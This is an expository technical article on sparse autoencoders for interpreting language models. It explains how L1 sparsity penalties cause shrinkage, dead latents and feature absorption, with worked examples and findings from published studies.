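# L1 sparsity penalties and the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features

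## Sparse autoencoders, sparsity penalties and dense latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that represents the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because the dictionary units (latents) tend to be easier to describe in words than the model's own neurons. A sparsity penalty in the training objective keeps most latents at zero on any given piece of text. The classic form, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of all latent activations. The kind of penalty and its strength affect which latents appear and how easily people can label them. Some latents fire on a tenth or even half of all text, often with no obvious meaning, and researchers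 disagree about whether these are by-products of training or real parts of the model's computation.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

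The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

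Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbour and −0.81 along the other two directions. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings but leaves the 0.31 as interference. If features are rarely active, they seldom interfere, and the extra storage outweighs the noise. Real models have many more than two dimensions, so they have far more room for this. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime with the inequalities active features ≪ neurons ≪ features.

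Neurons can mix unrelated features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found this in models they trained so that only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules superposition out. They traced the mixing to the objective on which language models train. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help predict four equally common, mutually exclusive continuations, A to D. If it fires for A alone, the model predicts A perfectly and gives the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two continuations, which lowers the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues therefore stopped trying to build models whose neurons each represent one feature, and instead tried to separate the features in the activations of ordinary models after training.

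### Encoding, decoding and the loss

Let x be an activation vector. An SAE of width M (the number of latents, usually much larger than the number of entries in x) processes it in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset from its input, takes the dot product of the result with each latent's input direction (a row of $W_e$), adds a bias and sets negative values to zero. The M numbers in f are the latents' activations, and a latent fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's output direction (a column of $W_d$), sums the results and adds back the offset to produce the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.

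A latent has an encoder direction that detects a feature and a decoder direction that writes it, and the two can differ. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean identical directions. Nanda attributes this to the encoder having to distinguish a feature from similar ones, while the decoder only has to reproduce it.

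Many papers use "feature" for both the concepts a language model operates with and the latents of an SAE. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) is more careful. It uses "feature" only for the model's concepts and "latent" for a direction the SAE learns, which may or may not encode a feature.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

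The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity coefficient λ times the L1 norm of f, which is the sum of the activations because none of them is negative. If the squared error on some token is 0.5, three latents fire at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.85.

Researchers want only a small number of latents to fire, but the number of active latents changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 norm provides a gradient because it falls smoothly as activations shrink. However, it penalizes the size of activations as well as their number, which causes shrinkage, a systematic lowering of activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction.

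Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Dividing every activation by ten and multiplying every decoder vector by ten cuts the penalty to a tenth but leaves the reconstruction and the set of firing latents unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at one.

### From sparse coding to language models

The idea of writing a signal as a sum of a few elements from an oversized dictionary comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the SAE to later work on images. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used the L1 formulation in 2011, while Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey instead kept only the largest activations in 2014. Latents in these early SAEs captured things like edges.

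The step towards language models came in December 2022 with Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey and colleagues at that AI safety company. They generated toy data from known feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty to reconstruct it. The decoder directions were close to the true ones, which surprised them slightly, since good reconstruction alone does not require it. This held only inside a "Goldilocks zone" of λ, almost an order of magnitude wide. Below the zone, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well but miss the true features. On a small six-layer language model, the results looked different enough that the team could not tell whether it had found anything real. Sharkey later suspected that those SAEs had not been trained for long enough.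 A more basic problem was that nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check a choice of λ, so much of the later argument about sparsity is about what to measure instead.

Two papers in 2023 made the method standard. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, supervised by Sharkey, applied it mainly to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Both teams found the latents more interpretable than neurons. Stronger dictionary-learning algorithms existed, but the Anthropic team preferred the SAE because it scales to billions of data points and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

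Some researchers have since become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Peng and colleagues review large evaluations in which SAEs perform worse than simple baselines at detecting or steering concepts that researchers specify in advance. They argue that SAEs are still valuable for finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. If they are right, labels matter even more, because a newly found concept is of little use if no one can describe it.

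### L0, firing frequency and width

Values of λ are not comparable across papers because papers scale the loss terms differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty over latents, whereas Conjecture also divided the penalty by the number of latents, which Sharkey later regretted. Researchers therefore compare SAEs by the resulting sparsity.

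Two statistics describe it. The firing frequency of a latent, also known as its density, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Take an SAE with four latents and a text of five tokens, where 1 marks a latent that fires:

| Token | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
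| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing frequency | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

The right-hand column adds up to 8, so L0 is 8/5 = 1.6. The firing frequencies also add up to 1.6. This is no coincidence: both calculations count the same eight firings and divide by five, one going by rows and the other by columns. In general, with $p_i$ for the firing frequency of latent i,

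$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

The average firing frequency is therefore L0 divided by the width. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) has 4,096 latents, of which 32 fire at each step, and its measured average matches 32/4,096, or about 0.8%.

An average L0 can hide large differences in how often individual features fire. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, has 16,384 features with base firing probabilities from 0.0005 to 0.4 and an L0 of 34. Firing rates also vary in trained SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and report that dense latents usually fire on 10% to 50%. Such latents are rare; in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found fewer than 80 in an SAE with about 131,000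 latents (under 0.06%).

Although these latents are rare in the dictionary, they can make up a large share of the latents active on a token. Seventy latents that each fire on 10% to 50% of tokens add between 7 and 35 to L0. If the SAE's L0 is 70, then 0.05% of the dictionary supplies 10% to 50% of the latents active on an average token. A random sample of latents will almost never include them, even though they appear constantly when a reader checks which latents are active on a particular word.

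### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 SAE, or ReLU SAE, is the design already described, in which a latent fires if its value is positive after the encoder's bias is added. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers train several SAEs with different values of λ and measure the L0 of each.

The TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes L0 directly, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled it to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

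*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into a gate that determines which latents fire and a separate path that sets how strongly they fire. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not shrink the magnitudes.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent has a learned threshold, and the SAE sets activations below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of firing latents. Because this count has no gradient, training uses an approximate one.

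All four designs limit total activity across latents but not how it is divided among them. With k set to 32, the firing frequencies must add up to 32, but one latent that fires on 40% of tokens uses as much of that sum as forty latents that fire on 1% each. Whether a dense latent survives training depends on how much it improves reconstruction relative to its share of the total.

### What "dense" and "distributed" can mean

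Both words describe several different things in this literature, and some apparent disagreements come from mixing them up.

A latent can be dense over tokens, meaning that it fires on a large share of text, but what counts as dense varies between papers. The "high density cluster" in the paper by Bricken and colleagues centres on latents that fire on about one token in 100,000. Sun and colleagues use a threshold of 10%, which is ten thousand times higher.

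A latent's direction can also be dense over neurons, which is unrelated to how often the latent fires. One latent in the same paper responds to Arabic script, and its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the latent can fire on at most about 0.16% of tokens. Nanda's replication found that 92% of decoder directions were dense over neurons. Superposition predicts this density, and SAEs are meant to recover features from superposition, so the density doesn't count for or against a latent.

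Finally, a concept can be spread across several latents, with no single latent representing all of it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, using five SAE designs that included L1, TopK and JumpReLU. The model represents concepts such as years, colours and days of the week along smooth curves or surfaces. In the SAEs, different latents covered overlapping parts of these curves and surfaces. Most of the SAEs had some latents that tracked the final digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade.

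Several latents can also fire together while each keeps a clear meaning. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to distinguish two kinds of code that are both called "distributed". In the first, which Olah calls composition, a network can represent a green square with one unit for green and one for square. Each unit has a meaning of its own, so composition poses no problem for labelling. In the second, sometimes called a "dense" code, the network can assign sixteen coloured shapes to the sixteen on-off patterns of four neurons, and no neuron means anything alone.

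The disputes over sparsity penalties concern both dense latents, which fire on many tokens, and concepts that no single latent represents. Either can occur without the other. A latent might fire on 40% of tokens and still track one property on its own, and a concept like the year can be spread across latents that each fire rarely.

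## What an L1 penalty does to a single latent

The effect of the L1 penalty is easiest to work out for one latent on one token. Let the latent's decoder direction be a vector of length one, and let a be the extent of the model's activation vector along that direction. (The SAE's offset is zero for now.) If the latent fires with activation c, the squared error is (a − c)² plus a part that c cannot change, because it points in other directions. The penalty adds λc. The best activation therefore minimises

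$$(a - c)^2 + \lambda c, \qquad c \ge 0.$$

The slope of this expression is 2(c − a) + λ, which reaches zero at c = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative and so not allowed, and the loss is lowest at c = 0. Hence

$$c = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

With λ = 1, three values of a give:

| a | Best c | Loss if the latent is silent | Loss if it fires at the best c | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
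| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9 | 2.75 | 6.25 |

The penalty sets activations below λ/2 to zero and subtracts λ/2 from the rest, so weak activations shrink proportionally more. With λ = 1, an activation of 3 shrinks by a sixth, while an activation of 0.8 shrinks by more than 60%. Statisticians call this soft thresholding, and it also occurs in the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove the formula for a dictionary of mutually perpendicular directions, where the loss splits into one such problem per latent.

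Because the threshold applies to each latent separately, the amount lost depends on how a property's strength is divided among directions. With a threshold of 0.5, a property of strength 3 along one direction is reduced to 2.5. If the same strength is spread evenly over 36 perpendicular directions, each gets 3/√36 = 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the SAE loses the whole property. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for randomly spread properties, in which the recovered part shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They offer it as one reason why latents that researchers had labelled as "reasoning" often respond to single words such as "wait". Such a word has one stable direction, while the reasoning around it varies from text to text. They call the model a motivation for their experiments because it describes the best code for a fixed dictionary and doesn't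 cover how an SAE learns its dictionary.

### Strength, frequency and a place in the dictionary

The loss is a² when the latent is silent and λ²/4 + λ(a − λ/2) when it is at its best activation. Each saving in the table is the difference between these two losses, (a − λ/2)².

Neither the threshold nor the saving in loss depends on how often a latent fires. On any given token, the threshold is the same for a latent that fires on half of all tokens as for one that fires once in a million. Frequency matters only because training minimises the average loss, which a latent reduces by its saving per firing multiplied by the fraction of tokens on which it fires.

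With λ = 1, a latent that has a = 1 on half of all tokens lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 per token on average, while one that has a = 5 on one token in a thousand lowers it by 0.001 × 4.5² ≈ 0.020. Including both gives the lowest loss, but if the dictionary has room for only one, the frequent latent is the better choice because it lowers the loss about six times as much. To match it, the rare latent would have to fire on about one token in 160, or have a ≈ 11.7 when it fires.

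A larger λ can reverse the order. At λ = 1.7 the average saving of the frequent latent drops to 0.011, against 0.017 for the rare one, and at λ = 2 the frequent latent never fires because it is too weak. A latent with a = 5 on half of all tokens would still save 8 per token at λ = 2, five hundred times as much as the rare latent. In this simple model, a stronger L1 penalty removes weak latents first, and a strong latent that fires often is among the last to disappear. The original JumpReLU design instead penalizes each active latent by λ, which changes the saving per firing to a² − λ, but the average saving is still the saving per firing multiplied by frequency.

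### Offsets, encoders and decoder norms

The comparison above assumed an offset of zero. In a real SAE the offset is learned and the penalty does not apply to it, so it can take over part of a frequent latent's work for free. Suppose a feature has strength a on a fraction p of tokens and is absent from the rest, with p no greater than one half. If training also chooses the best offset, the average saving from adding a latent becomes

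$$p(1-p)\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)}\right)^2$$

whenever the bracket is positive, and zero otherwise. (For a feature present on more than half of tokens, it is cheaper to put the feature into the offset and use a latent to mark its absence.)

With a constant offset available, the frequent latent with a = 1 saves nothing, because an offset of 0.5 does equally well without it. The rare latent still saves 0.020. To save more than that, the frequent latent needs a strength of about 1.3, up from 0.7 without the offset. At a strength of 2 it saves 0.25, again far more than the rare latent. So frequency does raise the threshold, which doubles for a feature present on half of all tokens but rises by only 11% for one present on a tenth. The offset is less useful when a feature's strength varies from token to token, since a constant cannot match the variation.

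An SAE's encoder processes each token in a single pass with fixed weights, rather than solving a separate minimisation problem for each one. When the latents' directions are perpendicular, this still gives the exact minimiser, because a ReLU encoder that reads along the latent's direction with a bias of −λ/2 computes max(0, a − λ/2). In superposition, however, part of a comes from other features. For example, when five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours. A threshold of 0.5 removes this false reading as long as the feature's strength is below about 1.6.

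When directions overlap more heavily, the best activation for one latent depends on which others are active, and a small change in the input can change the whole combination of active latents. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that a single-layer encoder cannot follow these abrupt changes, and that this instability causes much of the difficulty with L1 training.

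The threshold formula requires each latent's decoder vector to have length one, which Bricken and colleagues enforced. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), the interpretability team instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Shrinking the activation and lengthening the vector by the same factor then leaves the penalty unchanged, and the formula holds for the activation multiplied by the vector's length. The team considered this the most important change to its training method since the 2023 paper. In the same update, raising λ from 2 to 10 on a four-layer model's activations cut L0 from 82 to 9 and increased the normalised squared error from 0.10 to 0.25.

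### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived the constant subtraction for SAEs and then looked for it in Pythia-70M. Their loss averages the squared error over the n entries of the activation vector, which makes the subtraction nλ/2, or about 0.51 with their settings (n = 512, λ = 0.002). In five of the model's six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors.

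The length of the reconstructions alone overstates the shrinkage, because any SAE that misses part of a vector should return a shorter one, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their Gated SAE paper. For example, an unbiased SAE that misses 20% of the squared length returns vectors about √0.8 ≈ 89% as long as the originals. They therefore calculated the single factor by which all the reconstructions should be rescaled to minimise the squared error. By this measure, the reconstructions from L1 SAEs were still too small, and more so as λ rose, as the formula predicts.

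A more direct test keeps the choice of latents fixed and adjusts only their strengths. Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale factor and continued training without the penalty. The same latents fired on the same tokens, but the squared error fell by 6%. The language model also recovered 16% of the predictive performance (measured as perplexity) that it had lost when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its real activations. When the decoder directions could change too, these figures rose to 9% and 24%.

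In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran a similar test on a toy model with known features, using a procedure from Gao and colleagues. Refitting the L1 SAE's activations raised them by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of its error. In a TopK SAE of similar sparsity, which does not penalize activation size, the average activation changed by only 0.05%. Refitting still removed 65% of the TopK error, so not all of the 91% reflects shrinkage. The evidence for shrinkage is that the L1 activations rose together, while the TopK activations did not.

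In layer 5 of Pythia-70M, Wright and Sharkey found that latents that fire more often needed larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.57 between the added strength and the logarithm of frequency. This contradicts the simple formula, in which the penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent, so the correction should not depend on frequency. The offset effect would produce a trend in the same direction, but it changes the subtraction by only about 1% for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, so it can hardly explain a trend across the whole dictionary. Wright and Sharkey also expected encoder noise to weaken rare latents most, but that is the opposite pattern, and their correction could not repair it. They concluded that suppression falls mainly on latents with frequent but weak activations.

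Gated SAEs address shrinkage during training by penalising only the gate that controls which latents fire. An on-off gate has no useful gradient, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the L1 penalty to the positive values that feed it. They also require those values to reconstruct the SAE's input through a frozen copy of the decoder, which prevents the gate from turning off every latent. In their tests, the shrinkage disappeared, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for similar reconstruction quality.

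Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much of the performance gap between ordinary L1 SAEs and Gated SAEs comes from shrinkage. They froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. They concluded that the L1 penalty had also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling can't fix.

An L1 penalty on a latent's activation can also improve the latent's direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines TopK SAEs on activations that vary strongly along one dominant direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one aligned latent, or with the same loss using several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. An L1 penalty favors the aligned latent. For example, a latent at 60 degrees to the direction needs an activation of 2 to contribute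 1, so it incurs twice the penalty of an aligned one. As predicted, adding the penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 modestly reduced the share of the 50 most important latents that were only weakly aligned with the dominant direction, from 94% to 73%.

### Dead and ultra-rare latents

If a latent stays below its threshold on every token, its ReLU always outputs zero and its gradient is also zero, so training on the ordinary loss cannot reactivate it. Researchers usually call a latent dead once it has not activated for 10 million tokens, so they can mistake a latent for a very rare feature for a dead one.

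New latents are especially likely to go silent because they start with random directions. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe scales activation vectors to an average length of √n, so for a random direction, the magnitude of a is typically about 1. The recommended λ of 5 puts the threshold at 2.5. If the values of a are roughly normally distributed, they exceed 2.5 on only about 0.6% of tokens. If the full penalty applied from the first step, a new latent's direction would have little chance to improve before the latent went silent.

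Anthropic had described this kind of failure two months earlier. In the widest SAEs of the 2023 paper, most latents fell into an "ultralow density cluster", firing extremely rarely and with no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda's replication found that their encoder directions were nearly identical, while their decoder directions looked random. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024), these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so training lowered their activations whenever they fired and pushed most of their encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weights were on a few neurons with a weak but steady signal. Because that signal is nearly constant, a weight of the opposite sign acts as an additional negative bias, and training strengthened such weights as it lowered the activations. This accounts for the shared encoder direction. Anthropic concluded that the L1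 penalty had killed these latents "before they find a useful direction", though it presented the note as preliminary work.

Many latents can die. Wright and Sharkey counted between 72 and 422 dead latents out of 2,048 in the first five layers of Pythia-70M. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

SAEs without an L1 penalty also have dead latents, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and Chaudhry and colleagues found 80% to 88% dead in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient either. Reducing shrinkage does not prevent dead latents by itself. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests p-annealing, which gradually replaces the L1 penalty with one closer to a count of active latents, and reports that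 only about 73% of latents stayed alive on Pythia-160M. Adding a method that keeps encoder and decoder directions aligned brought the number of dead latents close to zero.

L1 training can also avoid most of these deaths. The early remedies were resampling, which restarts dead latents with new weights, and "ghost grads", which give them an artificial gradient. By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped both, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. Its new method kept the L1 penalty but raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training and initialized each latent's encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction. The team did not test every change separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Still, the result suggests that the high numbers of dead latents in 2023 came more from how training began than from the optimum of the L1-penalized loss.

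### What current recipes do instead

Many SAE trainers have abandoned the plain L1 penalty. In an Anthropic replication, Gated and TopK SAEs both gave clearly better reconstructions than L1 SAEs at the same L0. Another common reason for switching is still to avoid shrinkage; *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses TopK for this reason. TopK SAEs need their own protection against dead latents. Gao and colleagues copy the decoder directions into the encoder at the start of training and add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

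Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) describes a JumpReLU recipe with a tanh penalty, which levels off for strong activations and so hardly shrinks them. The recipe sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token, raises λ gradually throughout training, and adds a small loss that pulls inactive latents back towards their thresholds.

Chaudhry and colleagues vary the weight of the L1 penalty from latent to latent. The weight falls as a latent's average activation over all tokens, including those where it is inactive, rises. On Llama 3.1 8B, a latent with four times the reference average gets half the base penalty. This reduces shrinkage for well-established latents, but because the average is strength multiplied by frequency, it also lowers the penalty on latents that fire often. At an L0 of about 128, 39% of the method's latents were dead, compared with 80%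 for TopK without countermeasures, but the SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (47% against 66%).

In Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a chosen target. They also add a term, absent from the L1 penalty, that specifically penalizes latents that fire too often.

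## How sparsity pressure distorts the features that survive

A latent that survives the L1 penalty can still misrepresent the language model's features. If one latent can replace two with a lower total activation, training moves towards using just one, even when the language model represents two separate features.

### Why one merged latent is cheaper than two

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. One is general, "starts with S", and the other is specific, the word "short". The specific feature never occurs without the general one. If each has its own latent, both latents fire at 1 on the word "short", so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

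The "short" latent could instead point halfway between the two features. Its decoder vector has length one, so its activation must be √2 ≈ 1.41 to reconstruct both features at full strength. The reconstruction is the same as before, but the general latent must now be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include "starts with S" twice.

| Token | Separate latents | L1 cost | With a merged latent | L1 cost |
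|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | general 1, specific 0 | 1 | general 1, merged 0 | 1 |
| "short" | general 1, specific 1 | 2 | general 0, merged 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged latent still has a lower loss than separate latents when shrinkage is taken into account. With λ = 1 and every activation set to the value that minimizes the loss, the full loss on "short" is 1.5 with separate latents and 1.16 with the merged one.

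*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this pattern feature absorption and proved that it lowers the sparsity penalty without harming reconstruction. The proof allows the merged decoder vector to be longer than one, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the length at one and extends the result to features of any strength. The penalty on separate latents is the sum of the two strengths, while the penalty on a merged latent is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with those strengths as its sides, which is always less than the sum. Penalties that count active latents have the same bias, since the count on "short" drops from two to one. In a TopK SAE, this frees one of the k active latents for something else.

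An SAE can implement absorption with a small change to its encoder. If the general latent's encoder direction is "starts with S" minus "short", its activation is 1 on "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Its decoder direction is still "starts with S", so inspecting the decoder alone would not reveal that the latent misses "short". Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could help detect absorption, though such a mismatch can have other causes.

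Absorption also occurs in an L1 SAE trained on artificial data with four perpendicular features of strength 1, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the frequent one, the SAE learned one latent for the pair and another for the frequent feature alone, and still recovered the other two features. The frequent feature's latent then fired on only 20% of inputs, so absorption also makes a general latent fire less often than the feature it represents.

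Absorption can be partial. A merged latent reconstructs its two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match them if their strengths vary separately. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, the general latent fired weakly on inputs containing both features, as a correction. It fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another test, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The merged latent then absorbed less of the general feature, and the general latent fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both.

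### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using features with known correct answers, the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that asked for a word's first letter. They recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at the word itself. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from this vector. They then searched the SAEs of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, for the latent whose encoder direction best matched each probe.

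One or two latents stood out for every letter, but no SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents usually fired on the right words but missed many of them. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer but fired on more wrong words. The F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error, peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the pattern differed from letter to letter.

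One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that looks like a good detector of words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). It does not fire on "short", although a "starts with S" probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent does when it fires.

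Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the probe direction from the latent's decoder vector, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. These results show that the model used the absorbed component to identify S as the first letter of "short", and they are stronger evidence than the similarity of directions alone.

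Someone who labels the main latent from the examples on which it fires most strongly will see words that start with S and label it "words that start with S". The label fits every example, but the examples don't show that the latent fails to fire on one such word. Chanin and colleagues consider this most serious when someone relies on a latent to catch every instance of a behaviour, such as bias or deception.

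To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents activate. They counted a word as a case of absorption if setting one other latent to zero had a far larger effect than zeroing any other, and that latent pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

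The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token and changing the activations at the word has little effect. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, replaces this intervention with a direct measurement of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction, which works at any depth.

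Chanin and colleagues expect frequent features such as spelling to be absorbed most, because absorbing them removes many firings. The direct evidence is weak. Jin and colleagues compared the frequency of the 26 letter features with their absorption rates in one SAE and found a rank correlation of 0.40 (p = 0.04), but the ordinary correlation of 0.30 was not statistically significant.

### Splitting, composition and collapse

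If more specific latents cover every instance of a general feature, the general latent is unnecessary and can disappear from the dictionary. This is one form of feature splitting, in which a single latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They do not consider such splits a problem in themselves, because both latents are easy to identify and a user may want either level of detail. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and its label still seems right.

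"A Is for Absorption" measured feature splitting by training probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and counting a split whenever an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits were more common at low L0, where fewer latents are active on each token.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) tracks individual latents across SAEs of increasing size, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The paper also cites a study by Patrick Leask and others in which only a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the width represented new concepts, while the rest covered existing concepts more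 sparsely.

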